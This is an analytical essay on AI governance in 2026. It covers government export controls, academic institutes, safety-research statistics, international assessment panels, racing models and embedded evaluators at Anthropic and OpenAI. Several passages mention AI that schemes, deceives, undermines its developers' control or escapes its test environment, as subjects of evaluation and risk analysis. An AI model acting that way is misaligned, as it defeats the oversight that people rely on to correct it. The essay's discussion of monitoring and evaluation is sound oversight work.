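Elections can also speed up government action. In an NBC exit poll for the November 2026 midterms, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. The Democrats won both houses of Congress and promised investigations. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

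The case that industry has captured the government is strong, but some evidence points the other way. Trump's two leading AI advisers were venture capitalists until both stepped down in 2026, and in September he asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing". But three months earlier he had shut down one of the leading companies' best models, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support. A captured government would probably treat the industry as a whole better. Dependence is the more likely problem, because public testers regularly need the companies' models, their technical advice and often their former employees, which makes it hard to be tough on the companies.

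### Secrecy and arbitrary power

Some secrecy is sensible. If officials published their tests for cyberattacks, developers could train their models to do well on those tests alone, and attackers would learn which weaknesses worried the government. But the rules should be public, because companies can't comply with conditions they haven't seen, and voters can't judge whether officials are applying them fairly. Collecting sensitive details about every frontier model also makes a government an attractive target for spies.

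The Center for American Progress gives an example of how a president could abuse the present system. Officials could name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner", giving it early access to the best models before an election, and refuse the Democrats the same access. They could also delay one company's model while approving a rival's. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, but people outside the government might not know if it had happened.

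Trump's dispute with Anthropic makes such fears more plausible. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The export controls may still have been a response to a real danger. But when a government has quarrelled with a company and won't explain its decisions, outsiders can't reliably tell a safety measure from a punishment. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of a licensing regime because it is arbitrary and acts after the fact.

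Officials could use the same threat again. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said the administration would probably impose export controls on any company that didn't "cooperate". Cato worries that this administration or a later one could punish a company over a model it considered biased or "too woke". Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes the June order as another case of a president governing by broad discretion and bypassing ordinary rules.

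These objections are about how a government uses its power, and few of the critics think it should have none. Anthropic itself said in June the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law, as Defensemirror.com's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reported.

### Laws, institutions and resilience

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to write a process that lets a president restrict a dangerous AI model for a limited time. The president would have to disclose the decision, defend it in court if the company sued, and perhaps accept a vote in Congress to overturn it. This seems about right, because an official who discovers a dangerous flaw can't wait a year for a new regulation, and a temporary restriction lets the government act first and justify itself afterwards. Judges might still defer to national security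 claims they can't easily check, so the disclosure rule would matter as much as the right to sue.

Passing such a law will be difficult because the Democrats' 56 seats in the new Senate fall short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster and the 67 needed to override a veto. Congress could take some smaller steps sooner through its budget. Giving CAISSI the same funding as its British counterpart would cost less than $100 million a year, and Congress could require it to publish its results as a condition of the funding.

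Reformers have also tried to make politicians consider the long term. The Global Priorities Project suggested political representation for future generations and a UN office for reducing existential risk. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who reviews how public bodies take long-term effects into account. The commissioner can advise and criticise but can't veto decisions. Stronger powers would raise the question of who should speak for future people, who can't vote their representatives out.

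In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), who are founding a non-profit called STABL, call for broader reform. They accept that AI could transform society, but expect the speed of that change to depend more on people and organisations than on what the models can do. They therefore see institutions as an important source of stability, but one that needs serious reform to keep working. They regard resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's dangers and want it to become central, alongside work on making models safe.

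Resilience means being able to withstand a shock, adapt and recover. RAND (2026) has recommended it as the main goal of AI policy because experts disagree so much about how AI will develop. Resilience to cyberattacks means fixing software quickly and keeping hospitals running when their computers fail. Resilience to an engineered pandemic means stockpiling protective equipment and detecting outbreaks early. Most of these measures would help whether or not the attacker used AI, and none requires China's agreement or a secret order to a company.

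Governments neglect resilience partly because it is ordinary, slow policy work. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay on Kapoor and Narayanan's site AI as Normal Technology, blames a rigid federal government and officials' finding it easier to justify restricting a few AI companies than changing the rest of society. It warns that politicians who don't invest in resilience now may later feel forced to impose harsher, less effective restrictions.

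The argument is strongest for misuse by criminals, terrorists and hostile states. The essay acknowledges that attackers don't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt a new technology, so defenders need to be ready early. Resilience offers less protection against an AI that escapes human control and keeps finding ways around each new defence, and recovery is impossible after extinction. A government that takes this danger seriously also needs the power to block a model's release, even if it has spent generously on vaccines and software repairs.

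## What can universities and scientific bodies add?

A government that might block an AI model needs advice from people who work for neither the company nor the minister. Universities can supply some of these advisers, and scientific panels can set out the evidence in a form that rival governments accept. But neither can make anyone follow the advice, and universities are often slow to hire and short of computing power. Oxford closed the best-known institute in the field while much of the institute's largest grant was unspent.

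### What academic work adds

Academic critics can find mistakes that nobody inside a project has a reason to look for. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) gives an example from physics. Before large particle accelerators started up, physicists had to estimate the chance that a collision would create something that could destroy the planet. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that when such an estimate is tiny, an error in the reasoning may be far more likely than the disaster. Suppose a review estimates the risk at 1 in a billion, but its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, in which case the risk is 1 in 10,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the review's estimate.

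Universities also bring many disciplines together. The insurer Amlin asked the Future of Humanity Institute whether it was dangerous for the whole industry to rely on the same few catastrophe models. To answer, the institute studied psychology and the sociology of insurance as well as statistics, and by 2015 it and Amlin had produced a system for scoring the risk.

Training takes longer to produce results. From 2018 the institute gave promising young researchers two years to learn and choose their own problems, and several junior researchers later worked in government on technology policy. A professor with a permanent post can also keep studying pandemics during the decades when ministers have lost interest. Sandberg concludes that long-term funding with few restrictions is worth more than a large sum.

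Academic standing also helps researchers reach politicians. Parliament invited at least eight people from the institute to give evidence, and a British prime minister quoted Ord's *The Precipice* at the UN. But scientists can use their standing to define a problem too narrowly. The Asilomar meeting on gene splicing brought together about 150 molecular biologists, a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist. Sundaram notes that they left biological warfare off the agenda while the Soviet Union was building up its secret weapons programme.

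### Oxford, Cambridge and Montreal

Oxford set up the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 as a three-year project. With three salaried researchers besides its director, Nick Bostrom, it produced 40 journal papers and five books in under two years. Until 2016 its main funders gave about £4.2 million in total. Roughly 60% came from an Oxford school that the technology writer James Martin had endowed, and the rest from Amlin and private donors. Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history. The institute grew to about 40 staff.

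The institute couldn't spend much of that money, because the faculty had little capacity to process new appointments and in 2020 froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. Lead researchers left. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, quoted in Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds". According to Sandberg, getting access to one small grant took 308 emails after both the funder and the university had approved it.

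Sandberg worked at the institute, so this is an insider's account, though he admits that he and his colleagues neglected university politics and misjudged how other departments would take their messages. The political scientist Daniel Drezner relays another explanation from the Guardian. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email from 1996, and Émile Torres, who had found it, understood it to be the last straw for the faculty. The email may have influenced the final decision, but it can't explain a freeze that began about three years earlier. Whatever the reason, a rich outside donor couldn't protect the institute from a host that controlled its appointments.

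The Cambridge centre, CSER, opened in 2012. Its founding executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been an administrator at the Oxford institute. The centre has ties to the founding movement's donors, but Luke Kemp was still able to co-write *Democratising Risk* while he worked there. Official bodies also commission work from the centre's researchers, such as the review that Sundaram and Mani wrote for the UN's disaster office.

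Mila, an AI institute in Montreal founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is much larger than either, and the Canadian and Quebec governments provide much of its money. Most of its work isn't about safety, but *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the EA Forum, lists it as leading 46 safety papers at three top conferences since 2019. Only MATS, a fellowship programme, led more, with 48. The count overstates Mila's role, because it includes some papers that Mila's members only co-wrote or mentored. Public money makes the institute less dependent on the movement's donors, but the two governments also want Canada's AI industry to grow.

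### Measuring the field

Jehn and colleagues searched an open catalogue of research in July 2024 for documents that mention existential or global catastrophic risk. They found 3,437, grouped them by how many references they shared, and discarded groups that used the terms in another sense, such as a risk to a patient. The literature grew from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, but no single journal serves the whole field. About three-quarters of the authors were men, judging by first names, as were the ten most prolific.

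The search could find only people who use the field's vocabulary. Scholars have studied nuclear war for decades, but it doesn't appear as a separate group, presumably because most of them use different terms to describe their subject.

Estimates of what universities and scientific bodies add to AI safety depend on which research is counted. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a data project at Georgetown University, used a machine-learning model to search English-language research for anything close to the subject and found about 45,000 articles. *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026) looked at papers on generative AI. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) and the EA Forum post both used language models to sort conference papers by title and abstract, with narrower definitions centred on highly capable systems.

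| Source | Papers examined | Share about safety |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI research in English, 2018–2023 | About 2% |
| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 papers on generative AI, 2020 to March 2025 | 12%, including reliability |
| Silva | 69,290 papers at ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 55,794 papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 | 0.3% in 2019, 8.3% in 2026 |

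ETO's share is the lowest despite its broad definition, because it compares safety with all AI research, including routine applications. Both conference studies found that the share has risen steeply. They aren't fully independent, since both used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but Silva checked a sample with a model from another family. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics at all.

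Despite the field's rapid growth, few published papers address the most alarming scenarios. In Silva's count, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72% of safety papers. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers are mainly about controlling untrustworthy models, deceptive scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. The EA Forum post puts 101 of its 2,328 papers in those four categories, or 4%. Interpretability may also help to detect a scheming model, and much of the work in the four categories appears in company reports and blog posts that neither study covers. But work published that way doesn't go through conference peer review.

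Silva mainly objects that safety researchers ignore people whom AI already harms. Eight of the safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. But Silva acknowledges that the definitions used to sort the papers put most research on racial bias under ethics from the start. The evidence on methods is stronger. About 94% of safety papers rely on automated measurements, about 1% study people, and 0.8% use evidence from systems in actual use. The scarcity of evidence from actual use should also worry people who care mainly about catastrophes, because a model can pass a laboratory test and then behave differently once people depend on it.

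The founding movement accounts for a shrinking share of this research. According to *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The method misses perhaps a tenth of such links, far too few to change the trend.

### A shared account for governments

Assessment panels summarise research for ministers, who will not read a thousand conference papers themselves. A summary by scientists from many countries is harder to dismiss as one country's propaganda. The International AI Safety Report began at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, after which the British government asked Bengio to chair it. The UN created a separate scientific panel in 2025. Both resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but governments have less control over their text.

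| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | Britain chose the chair, who leads the writers; governments nominate advisers | The General Assembly appoints 40 members from the Secretary-General's list | Governments and other bodies nominate authors; an elected bureau selects them |
| Who controls the text | The writers | The members | The authors, but governments approve the main summary line by line |
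| Limits on advice | No specific policy recommendations | "Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" | Policy-relevant but not prescriptive |
| Main reports | About once a year | Once a year | Every five to seven years |

The second edition of the safety report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), has more than 30 writers. Some come from groups close to the founding movement, such as Forethought and Epoch AI. Others, such as Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, doubt that AI's abilities alone will determine the pace of change. Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies commented on drafts, but the writers decided which comments to accept. If experts can't settle a disagreement, the report can record the dissent, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024).

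Advisers from 29 countries, including China, reviewed the 2026 edition. The United States isn't on the list, though many of the writers work there.

A panel that can't recommend policies can still influence them through its choice of topics. The 2025 edition of the safety report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition dropped these topics to concentrate on risks from the most advanced AI, partly because the UN panel could take up the wider concerns. This division of labour makes sense, but a government that reads only the safety report will get the narrow view of safety that Silva criticises.

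The UN panel's rules make it harder for one country or company to control it. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Companies may help fund the panel if their contributions are public. The panel may not study military AI, which excludes some of the most dangerous uses. The Assembly can reconsider the panel's mandate in the session that begins in September 2027.

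The Secretary-General's office chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the United States and Paraguay voted against. According to the Inquirer, the American delegate said her country wouldn't "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. The panel can't set or enforce rules, but the objection matters because most of the leading AI companies are American.

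The ban on recommendations still allows a panel to say what a goal would require. The climate panel has told governments that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% between 2010 and 2030, without telling them to adopt that limit. An AI panel could set out what inspectors would need to detect a secret training run, and leave governments to decide whether they want inspections. Such statements are harder to write for AI, because researchers have no measure of danger as widely accepted as temperature.

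Governments often delay and weaken the climate panel's summaries, but they can't easily disown a text they have approved line by line. The AI panels work faster, but governments haven't committed to their findings in this way. The panels also have trouble keeping up with AI progress. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By December, models were often finishing jobs that take a person a day or more.

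### Computers, careers and publications

Universities still write most of the research. ETO's *AI safety* counts 646 safety articles from Carnegie Mellon University between 2019 and 2024 and 363 from Google, but other researchers cite Google's articles more than twice as often on average. Few universities can afford to train or even run the largest models, so academics usually study smaller ones, and their results may not hold for larger models. Academics can instead work with a company. Google DeepMind's staff appear on 107 of the conference papers in the EA Forum post but lead only 42. These partnerships give academics access they couldn't buy, though a company can end one if it dislikes the results.

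Companies also hire the researchers. Allan Dafoe, who started the Oxford institute's programme on AI governance in 2017, later joined Google DeepMind. Jan Leike, another former researcher at the institute, later led safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic. Their moves may have made those companies safer, but a researcher who joins a company can no longer review it as an outsider and can't easily train students.

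Academic rewards also discourage the slow, interdisciplinary work that is needed. Someone who needs three papers to get a job will prefer a quick experiment on a public benchmark to a two-year study of how a hospital uses AI. Hiring committees tend to favour people from their own discipline. Sandberg recalls that the institute found it almost impossible to appoint senior staff from outside philosophy.

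Donors can free researchers from some of these pressures. In its early years the Oxford institute sought academic grants and took on less relevant work to meet their requirements. Unrestricted money from Open Philanthropy later let it choose its own questions. But a donor who funds only people with similar interests can shape the agenda without attaching conditions.

### Paying for rival ideas

Drezner, who teaches a course on the end of the world at Tufts University, argued in 2024 that rich donors dominate the debate on existential risk because ordinary interest groups rarely form to prevent disasters that seem decades away. He finds longtermism and the other ideas that have filled the gap absurd when taken to extremes, but says critics won't defeat them without offering something better. He therefore thinks established foundations should pay for rival thinking. Otherwise, he argues, scholars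 will gravitate to the billionaires and avoid telling them unwelcome truths.

Drezner is unfair to the donors when he attributes their interest to bad science fiction, and he groups longtermists with people who want to speed up AI, whom many longtermists oppose. His claim about money fits some of the evidence. Safety papers at the three top conferences credit Open Philanthropy 120 times and the next philanthropic funder on the post's list 10 times, though those 120 are only about 5% of the papers. One donor's influence is probably much greater in the small field of existential risk, where a single grant could pay for most of an institute.

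Established foundations have done this before. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that dates from 1925, put £10 million into a Cambridge-led centre on the future of AI that opened in 2016. But foundations have their own preferences and can stop funding a field, as MacArthur did with its work on nuclear weapons. An endowed professorship costs several million dollars but would avoid part of this problem, because once the university has the money, the donor can't take it back if he or she dislikes the professor's conclusions.

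## What should AI companies do themselves, and who should check them?

AI companies have to do much of the safety work themselves, because nobody else has their newest models or can change how those models are trained. But competition rewards companies for moving faster than is safe, and outsiders can't yet check how much effort goes into safety. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises, but the evaluators are there by invitation, and neither company has to follow their advice.

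### Work that has to happen inside

A company can use a powerful model for months before anyone outside knows it exists. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Staff with access to the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. If such a model were dangerous, the first signs would probably appear inside the company. Researchers there can also change a model's training when they find a fault, while outsiders testing the finished product can only report it.

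Safety research also uses a lot of computing power. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, three times what donors expect to give to AI safety in the whole year. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) takes that figure from the company's stock market filing and also cites Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026. If that week was typical and research took up 70% of all computing, Anthropic's computing for safety would cost over $900 million a year, about half of what donors expect to give.

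Only the companies can test a model before their own staff rely on it, watch what its agents do on internal systems, and stop thieves from copying it. That doesn't mean they alone should judge whether they have done these jobs well enough.

### Why companies race

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. The heads of several rivals soon agreed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them.

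In their model, two firms each choose how fast to develop AI. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, rises at a fixed rate slower than the firms' top speed. Development is safe while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the leader passes it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does, but its own progress affects its earnings more.

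Suppose racing at top speed adds 20 percentage points a year to a firm's profit growth, a racing rival takes away 10, and safety advances at half of top speed. If both firms slow to the speed of safety, each gives up 5 points of growth. A firm that slows while its rival keeps racing gives up 10. If the risk of disaster beyond the threshold is the same at any distance, those two costs decide what happens:

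- At a risk below 5% a year, the firms can't sustain a lasting slowdown.
- Between 5% and 10%, they may race or slow down, depending on what each expects the other to do.
- Above 10%, a lasting slowdown is possible and endless racing is not.

At a risk of 4% a year, the two firms would therefore race, even though the chance of disaster within 20 years would be about 55%. They count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

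Faster safety research would help too, because firms would give up less by waiting for it. If safety advanced at three-quarters of top speed, the two cut-offs in the example would fall to 2.5% and 5%, and a slowdown would become possible at a risk of 4%. This is a good argument for funding safety research outside the companies, even if the companies do most of it. But if AI is already far ahead of safety, a slowdown may still fail because the leader may prefer to keep racing.

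The model takes safety progress as given, so it explains why firms race but not how much they spend on safety. The pressure to race probably affects this spending too, since a chip that runs safety tests can't help a company stay ahead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing a simplified race were more inclined to choose unsafe development. A game is weak evidence about a company with lawyers and a board, but the result fits the theory.

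More competitors may make catastrophe more likely. Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), models races between different numbers of companies, each spending 5% of its computing power on safety. The modelled chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Full coordination reduces it to 6%, but only by extending development from 18 months to 69. If the companies agree to a delay of at most 12 months, the chance is still 47%.

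### Promises about safety spending

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. It dissolved the team responsible for this research in May 2024, after both team leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised share.

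The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, 20% of the original amount is 1.25% of the total two years later.

In the journal Science in 2024, Yoshua Bengio and two dozen co-authors called for a more ambitious target, with at least a third of AI research and development budgets going to safety and ethical use. This target grows with the budget, but it covers more than preventing catastrophes, so a company could meet part of it with work on privacy or bias.

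Anthropic's 6% looks low compared with either target, although the three percentages measure different things. The figure is also rough, because it relies on staff's best-effort labels for a single week. Anthropic manages its computing power as one pool and doesn't assess it by individual workload. An auditor would therefore struggle to check a promise of 20% or a third, and a company could appear to keep such a promise by relabelling research that also makes its models more capable.

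### Should customers or research give up computing power?

A company that wants to use more computing power for safety has to take it from its customers or from capability research, the work that makes its models more powerful. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares these two options in a model of a single company. Gan assumes the company starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. It takes 18 months to go from AI that automates coding to AI that outdoes top human experts, with a 75% chance of losing control along the way. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

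Taking the computing power from customers reduces their service but doesn't delay research. Taking it from capability research delays each new model, which gives safety researchers longer to prepare but also means the company spends more time with dangerous models at each stage. In Gan's main case, the extra preparation matters more, so taking computing power from capability research reduces the danger by 25% more than taking the same amount from customers.

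Slowing research also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and may wait longer for the computing power that becomes free when capability research ends. If they could use all of that freed power immediately, they would lose 68% more from taking a unit of computing power from research than from taking it from them directly, so it would be better to take it from customers. If they could use none of it, they would lose 6% less from taking the unit from research, and research should give up some of its share. Taking the unit from customers is better for them if they could use more than 63.5% of the company's computing power after capability research ends.

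Gan then looks for the safest plan in which customers lose no more than 11.5% of the service they would have received during the 18 months.

| Plan | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Modelled chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting split | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers give up a fixed share | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| Customers give up more at the start | 50% | Over a third at first, later 5% | The rest | 51% |
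| Research gives up a fixed share, if customers can't use the freed computing power | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 55% |

Starting safety work early helps because safety knowledge reduces every later risk. Customers also give up less, because the company has fewer chips and weaker models at that stage.

The fall from 75% to 51% follows from Gan's assumptions and is not a forecast. If the starting risk is 25%, a similar plan reduces it to 14%. Gan also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses the top experts. In one version where the danger continues, a plan with fixed shares leaves the chance of catastrophe above 99%.

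The advice about which use should give up computing power for safety is just as sensitive. If capability research starts with more than 64% of the computing power, it should give some up, however much customers could use later. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that, on those figures, more computing power for safety should come from slowing capability research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%. Still, Anthropic says demand for its computing power has historically exceeded supply, which is a reason not to ration customers further.

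Gan's company also has no rivals that react to what it does. A real company that slowed its research might lose its lead, so it would want to know whether its competitors were slowing down too.

### METR at Anthropic

Competitors usually learn about a model only when it comes out. Fudenberg and Koh show that a long delay in finding out can ruin a slowdown, because a firm can build up a lead before anyone notices. They suggest that an evaluator inside each company, such as METR, could shorten the delay. In the example above, this would help only when the risk is between 5% and 10% a year. Below that range the firms would race even if they could see everything, and above it a slowdown could last without an evaluator.

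In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to independent assessments of their safety controls. The accord doesn't specify how much computing power should go to safety. In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

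METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models work, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can also publish freely, while those at the lowest, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need permission to publish.

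Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Unlike METR, those examiners have legal authority, and the bank can't dismiss them. METR runs on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it also depends on the companies in a small way because it accepts free use of their models.

An assessment under an earlier agreement shows how much redactions can matter. METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

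Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable argument for keeping the methods secret, but a weaker one for hiding the speed itself, which competitors would need to know to trust a slowdown. METR published an overall estimate of the speed, but the redactions kept it from giving more detailed ones.

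The assessment still gave the public information that Anthropic hadn't. METR said the company's August risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but they thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

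### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access" there too. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks to find out how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation.

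ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the other two agreements. METR will carry out two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will examine what happens inside models during training. It will publish its findings, but their main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

This is less than Altman promised. Apollo's team can freely discuss their work only with employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone else. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, according to a safety researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards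 exist yet for this kind of evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo's publication rights are stronger than its access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say so, and readers will then know that something is missing, though they may not know what.

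Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say on so much of what is being investigated. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) The criticism is fair, but while OpenAI has a lot of control over what the assessors see, it has less over what they conclude. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

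Outside evaluators also have too few people, which limits how much even full access to a company's records can help. The three researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face spent only six days at OpenAI. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgement than human researchers.

### Could rivals inspect each other?

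Other AI companies have the experts that evaluators lack, and a reason to look hard for a competitor's mistakes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has offered a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which frontier AI companies check each other under independent supervision. Inspectors would look for security problems before a model's release, such as ways for it to escape the restricted environment where the company tests it. According to Manifund, Jaan Tallinn will give at least $5 million, and another $5 million if other donors contribute twice as much. The fund may also give grants to help start inspections.

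Mutual inspections would show each company how far the other had got, which Fudenberg and Koh's slowdown requires them to know. But inspectors could take secrets back to their own company or exaggerate the faults they find. An independent supervisor might limit both problems, for example by deciding which findings can leave the inspected company.

The $20 million prize is too small to persuade a company that doesn't want inspectors. It would buy about eight hours of computing at Anthropic's second-quarter rate of spending. It might still pay for a first inspection between two willing companies, and other companies could then copy the procedure. Only a government could make a company take part if it refused.

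### Should worried researchers stay?

Evaluators often depend on employees to tell them where to look, so it matters whether employees feel free to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

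The three dispute OpenAI's account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. The Associated Press reported that, according to Korbak, the company objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR. Korbak replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

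Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know. Even if OpenAI applied its rules correctly, other employees may now hesitate to talk to an assessor. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

The day before OpenAI's announcement, Bengio published a post called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. There is a good case for leaving. Safety researchers help a company sell its models by making them more reliable, and their presence can reassure customers and regulators even if managers ignore their advice. If they left, they could speak more freely and could work for evaluators or governments, which badly need people who know how these companies operate.

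The case for staying is that some of the work can only be done inside the company. A researcher who leaves loses access to unreleased models and any say in how the company trains them. If the most cautious people leave, less cautious colleagues will make the decisions. One resignation is unlikely to slow a large company down; a mass departure might, but each person would have to trust the others to leave too. Employees can also organise without resigning. The 1,386 who signed the July letter asked the US government to support international work on ways to control how fast the most advanced AI develops.

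Whether to stay at an AI company or leave therefore depends on the job. An employee has a strong reason to stay if they can delay a risky release or need an unreleased model for their research. But if their warnings have no effect and they can't safely repeat them to an evaluator, they would probably do more good outside. Companies that want such people to stay could promise in writing not to punish anyone for answering an approved evaluator's questions.

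## How did other global dangers become the business of large institutions?

Scientists warned about nuclear war, asteroids, damage to the ozone layer and climate change, and governments then took over much of the work. The scientists stayed on as advisers, grantees or officials, but no founding group remained in charge. The results have been very uneven. Governments have phased out almost all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, while carbon dioxide emissions have kept rising despite nearly four decades of government attention.

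| | Nuclear weapons | Asteroids | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the alarm | Physicists, some of whom had built the bomb | Astronomers and geologists | University chemists | Climate scientists |
| Who paid first | A Canadian businessman, then foundations | Universities and NASA | A US government research grant | Governments and UN agencies |
| What moved governments | Fallout, the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet collapse | Interest in Congress, a comet hitting Jupiter | Campaigns, a lawsuit, the ozone hole | Scientific meetings, the hot summer of 1988 |
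| How far budgets grew | $500m proposed in 1991 to secure Soviet weapons | From $3.7m in 2009 to $157m in 2019 (NASA) | Over $4bn in aid to poorer countries | About $2tn a year for clean energy, public and private |
| What the first group did next | Advised governments or joined them | Ran searches with NASA's money | Assessed the evidence for the treaty | Wrote the climate panel's reports |

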